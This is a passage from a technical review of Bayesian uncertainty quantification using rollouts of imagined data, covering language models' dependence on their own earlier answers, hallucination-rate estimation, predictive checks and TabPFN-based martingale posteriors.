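A Bayesian could produce any of these lists, and none of them has drift. The first follows the prompt's instructions. In the second, copying is rational because the first letter determines all the later ones. The spread is zero in the first list and $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}$ in the second, so in both cases it adds no information to the first forecast. Only in the third can two questions have the same forecast but different spreads, because the model may have more information about one population's opinions than another's. The prompt in *From Drift to Coherence* does not mention a population.

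### Copying or doubt

A habit of copying could also produce a stable list. Suppose the model mixes its first forecast $p_0$ with the share of A so far, where $N_m$ is the number of As among $m$ answers and $c$ is the weight of the first forecast:

$$p_m=\frac{c\,p_0+N_m}{c+m}.$$

This is the earlier urn in another form, so it is coherent for every $c$, even if $c$ is unrelated to what the model knows. Across rollouts, the final forecasts have variance $p_0(1-p_0)/(c+1)$. With $p_0=0.6$, the standard deviation is 0.35 for $c=1$ and 0.11 for $c=19$. If the model copies equally strongly on every question, the spread depends only on the first forecast.

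The reason for doubt is that a model should depend less on its earlier answers when it knows the subject, so $c$ should be high for subjects it knows and low for those it does not. Kim and colleagues' explanation for stabilisation does not require $c$ to vary in this way, because a list that summarises the model's own probabilities would steady the forecast even if the model responded to every list the same way.

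Other list-writing experiments suggest that models show patterns of this kind, though not always copying. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same size that Kim and colleagues used. When the model listed many random values in one output, their overall frequencies were closer to the requested distribution than in separate requests, but successive values were strongly correlated. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also found that lists came closer to the requested distribution. The best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions when it wrote lists, while 10 of the 11 models passed on none when each value was requested separately.

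One reason may be that models correct for their earlier answers. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked models to output 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. When the probability was just under one half, the first answer was almost always 0, but the second was usually 1. In lists of ten with a probability of 15%, most models gave exactly one 1 far more often than the roughly 35% expected by chance. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that prioritized matching the target frequencies over making its samples independent. This kind of correction makes the totals vary too little between rollouts and makes answers negatively correlated. Negative correlation is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence, because the covariance between answers equals a posterior variance, which can't be negative.

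A related effect occurs when a model can see its earlier answers. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models each question 30 times, either separately or in a single conversation that included the earlier answers. On requests for a random choice, the average share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% when asked separately to 29% in a single conversation. On hard factual questions, such as the fiftieth decimal digit of pi, it fell from 68% to 39%. On easy questions it hardly changed.

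This is the opposite of copying, and gives some support to the idea that repeated answers reveal uncertainty. Vo and colleagues found that the difference between the two settings helped identify wrong answers, raising the accuracy of accept-or-reject decisions by 2.9 percentage points on standard benchmarks. However, the useful signal was drift, the change in the average answer, which seeding and the self-consistency loss are designed to remove. A model may also vary its answers because it treats a repeated question as a sign that its last answer was wrong.

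### Dependence between two answers

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used repeated answers to measure epistemic uncertainty. The model answers a question several times, and each answer goes into the prompt before the next (Sharma and David, 2025, *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*). If the first answer changes the probabilities for the second, the method reports epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the few methods for language models that explicitly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

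The measure is the *mutual information* between the two answers. Let $q(a,b)$ be the probability that the model answers $a$ and then $b$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the separate distributions of the first and second answers. Then

$$I=\sum_{a,b} q(a,b)\,\ln\frac{q(a,b)}{q_1(a)\,q_2(b)},$$

which is zero if the answers are independent. For two tosses it is 0 for the fair coin in the first section and 0.057 nats for the coin of unknown bias.

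Mutual information gives a lower bound on the model's error if the right answers are independent. An ideal respondent, who knows the true distribution $r$ of acceptable answers, would not change it after seeing one of them. The divergence of the model's pairs of answers from the ideal pairs is then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,r\times r\big)=I+\mathrm{KL}(q_1\,\|\,r)+\mathrm{KL}(q_2\,\|\,r)\;\ge\; I.$$

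The bound doesn't require the martingale property or long rollouts, and it holds even if the dependence between answers comes from copying. But copying can make the bound positive even when the model's forecast for a single answer is perfect. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the model correctly gives each a probability of 50%. If it repeats whichever answer is in the prompt 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.19 nats, which is the error in its distribution over pairs of answers. The bound can also miss errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of zero.

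Sharma and David adapted the method to programming problems, treating two programs as the same answer if they behaved alike. On easy problems, the method's score for GPT-3.5 had a correlation of −0.22 with the share of tests that the model's program passed. A simpler score, which measures only how much five separate programs differ in behaviour, had a correlation of −0.56. Sharma and David suggest that the method's score did worse because the problems were unambiguous, which left little aleatoric uncertainty to separate. Their calculation may also have contributed, since in a worked example with three groups of programs they obtain a mutual information of 2.18, although the maximum is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

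Training can make copying a reliable sign of doubt. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and some with a random one. Questions sometimes appeared twice in the same prompt, so an earlier answer could be useful. After training, the model followed an answer placed in its prompt when the question had a fixed answer, even if the one in the prompt was wrong, and ignored it when the question was random. Training on ordinary text does much less to teach this distinction, and a model's own output contains no outside evidence.

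### An experiment that could decide

To distinguish copying from doubt, researchers could compare two groups of questions for which the model initially gives A a probability of 60%, but for different reasons. In one group, the prompt would describe a spinner that lands on A 60% of the time. The other would contain factual questions. The researchers would then insert a single A as the previous answer to each question, regardless of what the model would have answered, and measure the new probability of A. This probability should rise by about the same amount in both groups if the model merely copies, but only for the factual questions if its dependence on the previous answer reflects doubt.

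A difference would not show that the spread has the right size. Checking the size requires several real answers to each question. The researchers could use survey questions, ask the model to predict how successive people answered, and check that its forecasts for pairs of real answers are calibrated. The result of Johnson and colleagues from the first section would then apply. They trained networks in this way on images that several people had labelled. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to more than two answers, but the data it needs grow with the number of possible combinations. With five options, there are 25 combinations for two answers and 3,125 for five answers.

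The last step would be to replace the real answers with the model's own. If the model's forecasts are calibrated on real answers and it responds to its own answers in the same way, the spread between its rollouts would measure its uncertainty about the survey population. If it responds differently, for instance by compensating for letters it has already written, the spread would not measure that uncertainty, even if the forecasts had stopped drifting.

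## Using imagined data to predict wrong answers and poor fit

The spread between a language model's rollouts is hard to check against a true posterior, but we can check whether it predicts something observable, such as how often the model answers wrongly. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests this on ordinary in-context tasks, using prompts that contain real examples rather than the lists of repeated answers in the previous section.

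In one example, the prompt shows news snippets labelled World, Sports, Business or Science and ends with an unlabelled snippet about canoeists. Llama 2 7B gave the correct label, "Sports", in 18 of 24 answers. The other six, including "Olympics" and "Entertainment", were wrong, so the error rate was 25%. The goal was to estimate such a rate without knowing the right answer.

### A definition of hallucination

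They assume that each task has a hidden *mechanism* $f$, which plays the same role as the coin's bias and sets the probability of every response $y$ to a query $x$. A response is a *hallucination* if it is improbable under the true mechanism:

$$\log p(y\mid x,f)<Q_\epsilon(f,x),$$

where $Q_\epsilon(f,x)$ is the $\epsilon$-quantile of the log probability of responses that come from $f$ itself. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and normal noise, a hallucination is any response outside the central 95% interval. Even a model that knew the mechanism exactly would then hallucinate 5% of the time.

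The *true hallucination rate* is the probability that the model's response is a hallucination under the actual mechanism. Since nobody knows that mechanism, Jesson and colleagues average over the posterior for $f$ given the $n$ real examples $D_n$. This average is the *posterior hallucination rate*:

$$h_\epsilon(x)=\iint \mathbf 1\{\log p(y\mid x,f)<Q_\epsilon(f,x)\}\,dP(y\mid x,D_n)\,dP(f\mid D_n).$$

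### How the algorithm works

A language model provides no explicit mechanism $f$, so the algorithm uses a prompt extended with imagined examples instead. It does this because, by Doob's theorem, a Bayesian model's forecasts converge to those of a single mechanism drawn from the posterior as the rollout grows without limit.

1. Starting from the $n$ real examples, the model generates $m$ more, including both the queries and the responses.
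2. Using this extended prompt, the model generates $K$ responses to the test query. The $\epsilon$-quantile of their log probabilities is the threshold.
3. Using only the real examples, the model generates another $K$ responses to the same query. The algorithm computes their log probabilities under the extended prompt and records the share below the threshold.
4. The algorithm repeats these steps for $M$ rollouts and averages the shares.

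If the real examples make the task clear, the rollouts all continue the same task and few responses fall below the threshold. If the task is ambiguous, a rollout may follow one interpretation while many responses to the original prompt fit another.

The length of the rollout matters, as a simple case shows. Suppose each response is an unknown mean plus normal noise, with a flat prior on the mean and $\epsilon=0.05$. An exact Bayesian model would give these estimates:

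| Generated examples $m$ | 1 real example | 10 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 21% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 25% | 7.1% |
| No limit | 26% | 7.4% |

With no imagined examples, the two prompts are identical and the estimate is always 5%, however uncertain the model is. Short rollouts pull the estimate towards 5%. Five generated examples recover about three quarters of the excess over 5% when there is one real example, but only about 30% when there are ten real examples.

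### A check against the true rate

To compare the estimate with the true rate, Jesson and colleagues trained a small transformer on 8,000 datasets of noisy curves from random neural networks. They tested it on 200 new curves, using 40 rollouts of 100 generated points each. The estimated and true rates both fell as the number of real examples grew. The estimate was close to the true rate when there were few examples, but was increasingly too low when there were more.

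The researchers found the same pattern with other rollout lengths and sample sizes, so they looked for other causes. One possibility is that the network's predictions differ from the ideal ones. They also point out that the posterior rate and the true rate are different quantities. This difference can explain scatter between individual curves, but not an average that is too low. The posterior rate is the true rate averaged over the posterior, so for an exact Bayesian model the two must agree on average over many tasks drawn from the prior.

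Errors in the network are the more likely cause, because its imagined data contain the same errors. Suppose the network has no epistemic uncertainty about the curve, but its curve is wrong by one standard deviation of the noise. Its rollouts will follow the wrong curve and give an estimated hallucination rate of 5%, when the true rate is 17%. More real examples reduce epistemic uncertainty but may not correct this kind of error.

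For linear and cubic regression, two simpler problems with a known posterior, the estimates were close to the exact posterior rates. The researchers take this as support for their second explanation. However, the reported comparisons used only 1, 2 and 8 real examples, and the underestimate was worst with long prompts.

### Labelling text

The language experiments used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, open models from 2023 and 2024, on six labelling tasks:

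- **SST2** (whether a film review is positive or negative)
- **Subjectivity** (whether a sentence about a film is subjective or objective)
- **AG News** (the topic of a news item)
- **Medical QP** (whether two medical questions mean the same)
- **RTE** and **WNLI** (whether one sentence follows from another)

Prompts contained 2 to 32 real examples. For each query, the researchers used 10 rollouts of only 5 generated examples each, with 50 responses at each sampling step.

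The true mechanism is unknown for these tasks, so they first replaced the imagined examples with additional real ones and computed the same rate. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the estimates from imagined examples were close to those from real examples on all six tasks. This suggests that imagined examples affect the forecasts much as real ones do. Part of the agreement may be automatic, though, because with two possible labels, a label counts as a hallucination only if its probability under the extended prompt is below 5%. Both rates are therefore close to zero where the forecasts stay near 50–50.

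The second comparison was between the estimate and the actual error rate, using $\epsilon=0.75$. With two labels, any $\epsilon$ above one half makes every answer except the more probable label a hallucination. For Llama 2, the estimate followed the error rate on SST2, Subjectivity and AG News but not on the other three tasks, where the model did little better than guessing. For Gemma 2, it clearly failed to do so only on WNLI. Gemma 2 was also close to guessing on Medical QP, so the good match there surprised the researchers.

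At this setting, the estimate no longer measures epistemic uncertainty alone. For a coin known to land heads 60% of the time, the hallucination rate would be 40%, even though more data would not improve the model's predictions. The rollouts may also add little. If five imagined examples don't change which label is most probable, the estimate is one minus that label's original probability, which can be calculated without imagined data. The paper reports a strong correlation between its estimate and a measure of mutual information from similar rollouts, but it does not compare the estimate with one minus the original probability.

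Longer rollouts did not clearly help. On SST2, increasing the number of generated examples from 5 to 10 raised the average error in predicting the error rate from 0.041 to 0.045. With twice as many rollouts and responses, 10 generated examples predicted the rate based on real examples better than 5 did, but predicted the error rate slightly worse.

Jesson and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to too few examples from uncertainty due to a model's inability to do the task. Their method addresses only the first. If a model gives one label a probability of 70% but is right only half the time, the estimated error rate will stay near 30% unless the imagined examples change the model's preference.

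### Checking whether the model suits the task

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, address the second kind of uncertainty with a *posterior predictive check*. This standard Bayesian method compares real data with data that a fitted model would produce. If the real data look unusual by comparison, the model probably describes them poorly.

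The version they use sets aside some real examples, $x^{\text{test}}$. It draws a mechanism $f$ from the posterior and simulates a dataset $x^{\text{rep}}$ from it. A *discrepancy* $g$, such as the average log loss, measures how badly the mechanism explains each of the two datasets. The *posterior predictive p-value* is

$$p=\Pr\big(g(x^{\text{rep}},f)\ge g(x^{\text{test}},f)\mid D_n\big).$$

A p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of simulated datasets fit the model as badly as the held-out examples do. The researchers judge the model unsuitable if the p-value is below a chosen cutoff.

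The *generative predictive p-value* replaces the mechanism with a rollout, as in the hallucination method. The model extends the real examples with $m$ imagined ones, then generates a comparison dataset from the extended prompt, drawing each example independently. The method computes the log loss of the comparison dataset and of the held-out examples under the extended prompt. The p-value is the share of rollouts in which the comparison dataset's loss is at least as high as that of the held-out examples.

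Jesson and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exactly the posterior predictive p-value if the rollouts are endless. Their proof uses Doob's theorem, so the model must be Bayesian and each mechanism must give a different distribution of data. The log likelihood must also have a finite average under the prior. They leave the error from stopping rollouts early to future work. In a polynomial regression with a known posterior, p-values after 2 generated examples were close to those from a check without rollouts. The p-values approached the exact Bayesian values as the number of generated examples rose to 100.

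The check without rollouts scores both datasets under the original prompt, so it cannot distinguish noise from ignorance. In an example from the paper, two models predict a value with mean 0 and variance of about 1. Almost all of the variance comes from uncertainty about the mean in the first model and from noise in the second. For a held-out value of 0.5, the check without rollouts gives both models a p-value of about 0.62. The check that uses the mechanisms gives about 0.006 for the first model and still 0.62 for the second.

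A low p-value can therefore mean that the model is unsuitable or that it was given too few examples. Jesson and colleagues see this as an advantage for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. In their regression tests, lower p-values went with larger prediction errors for the rollout version, but not for the version without rollouts. But the rollout version can also reject a suitable model if the prompt is short.

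### Results on curves, images and text

The researchers tested whether the p-values could separate suitable tasks from unsuitable ones. For regression and images, they trained their own transformers and defined suitable tasks as those similar to the training data. For text, they used Llama 2 7B and defined suitable tasks as those on which it did much better than guessing.

| | Regression | Images | Text |
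|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Curves from random neural networks | House numbers | SST2, AG News |
| Unsuitable | Curves from a Gaussian process | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects | Medical QP, RTE |
| Real examples | 2 to 200 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 64 |
| Generated examples | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| Rollouts | 40 | 100 | 20 |

Both versions were informative on regression and images at every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.5. On images, both were more accurate than calling every task unsuitable, which would be right two thirds of the time. On text, the rollout version was always more than 50% accurate, while the other version did poorly with short prompts and low cutoffs. The rollout version generally missed fewer unsuitable tasks but rejected more suitable ones. With a cutoff of 0.05, it was usually the most accurate option.

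The results for Gemma 2 9B were very different. With SST2 as the suitable task and Medical QP as the unsuitable one, the rollout version rejected SST2 too often at every cutoff. The version without imagined data separated the two tasks well, so the rollouts probably caused the failure. Gemma's imagined reviews may have been more predictable than real ones, which would make real reviews look like a poor fit.

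Another weakness of the text results is that the discrepancy averages the loss over all tokens in an example, including the query. For a review of 24 tokens with a one-token label, going from certainty about the label to a pure guess adds only about 0.03 nats per token. The check may therefore detect unfamiliar medical or news text rather than an inability to label it. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only four datasets, and only two for Gemma.

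A cutoff of 0.05 gives a 5% false alarm rate only if a suitable model produces every p-value equally often. In the regression tests, the version without rollouts had about the expected false alarm rate, but the rollout version's rate varied with prompt length. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), which develops a related check for another class of generative models, notes that researchers must verify the conditions for calibration separately for each model.

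### How much depends on the Bayesian assumption

Both methods assume that the model's predictions for exchangeable data are approximately Bayesian, although Falck and colleagues had already reported violations of the martingale property in language models. In their paper on hallucinations, Jesson and colleagues reply that those tests are stringent and that a Bayesian view can be useful even if it is not exactly right. Chlon and colleagues defend the Bayesian view similarly, but their evidence concerns predictions on real sequences. Both methods also need good predictions on imagined sequences.

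The other assumption, that rollouts are long enough to identify a mechanism, was far from true in the language experiments. For a coin with a flat prior, 5 generated flips after 32 real ones capture only about 13% of the posterior variance, and so do 10 after 64. Where the methods worked with such long prompts, it was probably more because of the model's forecasts from the real examples than because of the imagined data. Longer rollouts could drift further, which is why *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* keeps its imagined data short.

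That paper also tried a martingale posterior, fitting simple statistical models to real and imagined examples together. The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. The two methods here avoid that choice because they take all their probabilities from the language model. But they use the same model to generate and evaluate the imagined data, so its errors can recur in the evaluation and go undetected.

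In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of evaluating such methods by how well they detect hallucinations, because a good score does not show that a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty. They propose changing one kind at a time, for example by flipping some labels in the prompt to add noise.

A useful test of the hallucination rate would be to make 30% of the labels in a long SST2 prompt wrong. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a good estimate should stay near zero, because the added uncertainty is aleatoric. With $\epsilon=0.75$, it should rise to about 30%. To test the p-value, researchers could scramble the held-out labels but not the prompt. If the p-value hardly changed, the check would be measuring how familiar the text is rather than whether the model can do the task.

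## Tests on foundation models for tables

Predictive resampling suits tables better than text. TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, is a *foundation model* for tables, which means its developers train it once for use on many new datasets. Like language models, it seems to violate the martingale property. Nagler and Rügamer therefore use it for only a single forecast and then switch to a rule that satisfies the property exactly, while Ng and colleagues use it to generate whole rollouts despite the apparent violation.

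### The most favourable large model

*TabMGP*, by Kenyon Ng, Edwin Fong and colleagues, chooses TabPFN over a language model for two reasons. First, TabPFN learned from tables simulated from a very wide range of priors, so training pushed its forecasts directly towards a posterior predictive distribution, while any Bayesian behaviour in a language model is a by-product of learning to predict text. Second, TabPFN ignores the order of the rows. It is also more practical for numerical outcomes, because it gives a probability for each of many small ranges and doesn't have to assemble a number from digits.

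These properties don't guarantee good rollouts. Training only approximates the ideal, and the three-toss example of Mittal and colleagues showed that forecasts can still drift even when they don't depend on the order of the observations.

The approximation can be very good for single forecasts. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind on a prior for which long MCMC runs could supply reference forecasts. The inputs came from a realistic table generator and the labels from small random neural networks. The network's log loss was only slightly higher than the reference's, and most of the gap occurred at table sizes that were rare in training. Rollouts can reach such sizes because every generated row makes the table longer.

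### One forecast from TabPFN, then a fixed rule

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer give two reasons for using the network only once. The first is the martingale property, and the second is the amount of computation. The work for each forecast grows at least with the square of the number of rows, so a rollout of $m$ rows takes on the order of $m^3$ operations.

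These tests also have a narrower scope than earlier martingale posteriors. The analyst fixes the inputs $x$, such as one patient's measurements, and uses them for every generated row, so there is no need to generate new inputs. The end of a rollout then describes the outcomes of infinitely many patients with those measurements, and the analyst can compute their mean or any quantile.

Let $P_0(y)$ be TabPFN's forecast probability that the outcome is at most $y$. Suppose the $k$-th generated outcome is $y_{n+k}$. Let $u=P_{k-1}(y)$ be the previous forecast for $y$, and let $v=P_{k-1}(y_{n+k})$ be the probability that the same forecast gave to outcomes up to $y_{n+k}$. The rule updates the forecast to

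$$P_k(y)=u+\alpha_{n+k-1}\big[H_\rho(u,v)-u\big],$$

$$H_\rho(u,v)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(u)-\rho\,\Phi^{-1}(v)}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. $H_\rho$ comes from a Gaussian copula, which describes how two quantities move together as if they were correlated normal variables. In this rule it spreads a bump of probability around the generated value. If $\rho=0$, the forecast doesn't change. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the bump narrows to a single point, like the duplicate ball in the Pólya urn. Nagler and Rügamer set $\rho=0.99$.

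The rule is an exact martingale. If $y_{n+k}$ comes from $P_{k-1}$, then $v$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of $H_\rho(u,v)$ over a uniform $v$ is $u$, so the average of $P_k(y)$ is $P_{k-1}(y)$.

The weights, or learning rate, control the width of the posterior:

$$\alpha_i=\Big(\frac{2}{i+1}\Big)^{\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac12+\frac{2}{1.1d+4},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. This choice comes from the theory of estimating a smooth curve without assuming its form, which gets much harder as inputs are added. The factor 1.1 makes the intervals slightly wider to allow for bias. At the rate of $n^{1/2-\beta}$ given earlier, halving the width of the posterior takes about 6 times as much data with one input and about 180 times as much with ten.

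Such slow convergence makes truncation a serious problem. Nagler and Rügamer measure the spread by the square root of the sum of squared weights. Stopping after $m$ generated outcomes reduces this to a fraction

$$C_{n,m}\approx\sqrt{1-(1+m/n)^{1-2\beta}}$$

of its final value. In the earlier example of 200 real rows, 1,000 generated outcomes and ten inputs, $C$ is about 0.62, so the intervals would be almost 40% too narrow. Getting $C$ up to 0.95 would take more than a million generated outcomes. They therefore divide the weights by $C$, up to a maximum weight of 1. With their default of only 50 generated outcomes and the same 200 rows, this makes the weights about four times as large.

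The sum of squared weights is only an upper bound on the relative variance, and a poor one when it exceeds 1. In this example it is 2.2. For the mean outcome with $\rho=1$, the posterior variance is exactly

$$\sigma^2\Big[1-\prod_{i\ge n}(1-\alpha_i^2)\Big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of TabPFN's forecast. By this formula, stopping after 1,000 outcomes makes the intervals about 20% too narrow rather than 40%.

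The same formula shows a more important problem. With 200 real rows and one input, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is $0.26\sigma$. With ten inputs it is $0.94\sigma$, so the average outcome is almost as uncertain as a single outcome. That could be right if most of the variance in TabPFN's forecast comes from uncertainty about the curve, but it is far too large if most of it comes from noise. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the forecast, the number of rows and the number of inputs. Two datasets can match on all three and still differ greatly in epistemic uncertainty, like the two coins with the same forecast in the first section.

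### How the fixed rule performed

Nagler and Rügamer first tested the method on simulated data with a known posterior. Each outcome was a sum of random smooth curves, one for each relevant input, plus normal noise. The tables had 50 to 800 rows and 1, 10 or 20 inputs, of which all or half were relevant. The exact posterior used the prior and noise level that generated the data.

Coverage was close to the 90% target in most settings, but fell to around 80% for some tables with 50 rows. It was too high for the median when half the inputs were irrelevant. With more than one input, the exact posterior narrowed much faster than the method's intervals as the tables grew. Part of the reason is that the exact analysis used information that TabPFN didn't have, namely that the effects were additive, which inputs mattered and how large the noise was. The test therefore shows that the intervals were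 usually wide enough, but not that they had the right width given TabPFN's own prior.

One test used 20% of the rows in each of eight real datasets as the table and predicted the 90% quantile of the outcome for the remaining rows. The method's coverage with TabPFN ranged from 79% to 99%, compared with 57% to 90% for an ordinary bootstrap that reran TabPFN on resampled tables. It took 5 to 21 seconds per dataset and was faster than the bootstrap on all eight. For medians, the method's coverage ranged from 70% to 100%.

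The true quantiles were unknown, so the comparison instead used predictions from a second network, which received the remaining 80% of the rows. Those rows included the outcomes it was predicting, so its predictions may have followed their noise. The second network may also share TabPFN's biases, in which case the comparison would not reveal them.

The method also depends heavily on the first forecast. If that forecast is three times too wide, the posterior for its mean will be too. The quality of first forecasts varies. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes and found that neither gave consistently better 95% prediction intervals. On a nearly noise-free formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, with 400 training points, TabPFN's intervals were about three times as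 wide as the Gaussian process's. On another test function with the same number of points and inputs, TabPFN's interval score (lower is better) was less than a third of the Gaussian process's.

Nagler and Rügamer used version 2 of TabPFN, and later versions may be a better starting point. *TabReliBench* (2026) ranks models by the coverage error of their 80% prediction intervals on 81 regression datasets. Version 3.5 has an average rank of 4.5 and version 2 has 5.8, where lower is better. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (2026) compared four tabular foundation models with older methods on 112 datasets. It reports that the foundation models scored systematically lower on size-stratified coverage, which checks coverage separately for small and large prediction sets. Both benchmarks concern single outcomes, so they test the predictions the method starts from but not how it divides the uncertainty.

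### Letting TabPFN generate every outcome

Ng and colleagues keep TabPFN for the whole rollout. Since a limit can exist without the martingale property, they argue that one should check whether the rollouts settle instead of giving up the model. Each step has two parts:

1. Draw the new row's inputs from the rows already in the table, both real and generated, as in the Bayesian bootstrap.
2. Draw its outcome from TabPFN's forecast for those inputs, given the whole table so far, and add the row to the table.

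At the end of each rollout, the analyst fits an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the completed table and records the coefficients. The distribution of these coefficients across rollouts is the posterior. It describes how the outcome varies with each input across the population, even if the true relationship isn't linear.

The experiments covered 30 set-ups, 11 with simulated data and 19 with real data. Each real-data set-up drew tables of 20 to 200 rows from a larger dataset and treated the coefficients from the full dataset as the true values. The researchers ran every set-up on 100 tables, with 100 rollouts per table and 500 generated rows per rollout. They counted how often a joint 95% region for all the coefficients contained the true values.

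The comparison methods included the Bayesian bootstrap, the copula rule of Fong and colleagues, and standard Bayesian regression with two priors. The table gives the range of coverage in each group.

| Outcome and data | Set-ups | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula rule | Bayes, prior from the data | Bayes, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, simulated | 7 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
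| Numerical, real | 9 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.66–0.95 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Two classes, simulated | 4 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.78–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Two classes, real | 8 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Five classes, real | 2 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.68–0.79 | not tested | 0.09–0.33 | 0.98–1.00 |

TabMGP did well on the real data, where its coverage was at least 90% in all but one set-up. The Bayesian bootstrap did badly on the small simulated tables because it can only repeat observed rows, and 20 rows are too few to estimate 11 coefficients. The copula rule was inconsistent. Its coverage was only 63% on one real dataset but always 100% on the two-class problems, where its regions were often much larger than TabMGP's.

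The weak results of the first Bayesian baseline are weak evidence about Bayesian methods in general. Its prior was centred on the estimate from the same table, with the matching variance, so it counted the data twice and roughly halved the posterior variance. With 11 coefficients, halving the variance lowers the coverage of a 95% region to about 0.45, which could by itself explain the coverage of 0.52 to 0.60 on simulated classes.

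The version with a wide prior avoids this problem, and its coverage was at least 0.96 everywhere. Ng and colleagues put it in an appendix because its regions were very wide. Comparing TabMGP with this version is more informative, and TabMGP still does well. TabMGP's regions, measured by the sum of the coefficients' posterior variances, were smaller in 18 of the 19 real-data set-ups and the same size in the other. With five classes, they were less than half the size of the wide-prior version's regions.

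Part of TabMGP's advantage on numerical outcomes comes from a poor assumption in the Bayesian baselines. The outcomes were scaled to a total variance of 1, but the baselines also assumed a *noise* variance of 1, as if the inputs explained nothing. In the simulated data, noise typically made up only about a tenth of the variance. With the right noise level, a standard analysis of the simplest set-up would have produced regions of size roughly 0.15, compared with 0.45 for TabMGP and 1.29 for the wide-prior baseline. TabMGP probably reached 100% coverage there because its regions are too wide.

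### Why coverage fell short on simulated classes

TabMGP's clearest failure was on simulated data with two classes, where coverage was 0.78, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.91 against a target of 0.95. With 100 tables per set-up, chance alone would rarely produce a figure below about 0.91. The Bayesian bootstrap had almost the same coverage with larger regions.

Stopping after 500 generated rows probably contributed to the low coverage. By the coin formula for real and generated data together, 500 generated rows after 100 real ones capture about 83% of the posterior variance. This makes each coefficient's interval only about 9% too narrow, but it would lower the coverage of a correct joint region for 11 coefficients from 95% to about 87%. Ng and colleagues also ran rollouts of up to 1,000 rows on three of the four set-ups, and the regions' coverage and size were largely stable by 750 rows, so stopping early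 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Bias is another candidate. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, measured it by giving TabPFN 2.6 many independent tables from the same source. In one test with 300 rows, the true average outcome at one point was 0.74, but TabPFN's estimates averaged 0.57. They also built 95% intervals from the estimated spread of TabPFN's predictions across tables. Near the edges of the data, the intervals' average coverage was between 68% and 94% in eight simulated problems. For a straight line, coverage was still about 85% with 3,000 rows.

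These tests concern predictions at one point, so they don't measure the bias in TabMGP's coefficients. They do support Nagler and Rügamer's decision to widen their intervals. Shi and colleagues found that an ordinary bootstrap overestimated the variance of TabPFN's predictions by 64% on average in the test with 300 rows. If that also holds for version 2, the bootstrap covered poorly in Nagler and Rügamer's experiments because of bias, not because it underestimated the variance. When Shi and colleagues added an allowance for bias, their average coverage near the edges reached at least 97%, with intervals about twice as wide as those of a method given the true bias and variance.

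A few of TabMGP's rollouts failed more obviously, with coefficients that jumped or diverged. When the real table had too little variety, the outcomes TabPFN generated could make the regression nearly unsolvable. Ng and colleagues recommend plotting the coefficients along the rollouts and distrusting the posterior if they haven't levelled off. The method is also slow, taking about 70 seconds per rollout for categorical outcomes and 200 seconds for numerical ones. Running 100 rollouts one after another would therefore take between two and six hours.

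### Which response is better?

The two methods measure uncertainty about different quantities. For a table of house sales, Nagler and Rügamer's method would measure uncertainty about the average price of houses with one particular set of features, and TabMGP would measure it for how much the price rises with each extra room, across all houses. The second quantity is usually easier to estimate because every row contributes to it.

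Ng and colleagues ran one direct comparison, using a copula rule that starts from TabPFN's forecast to estimate the population coefficients. It covered all or nearly all of the simulated cases, but coverage was only 67% on two of the real datasets with numerical outcomes and 17% on a third. They call the results mixed, but they had adapted the rule to a task for which Nagler and Rügamer did not design it, so this isn't strong evidence against the original method. Other quantities may need a combination of the two approaches. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) estimates average treatment effects by using martingale posteriors to turn TabPFN's forecasts at individual points into posteriors for whole functions.

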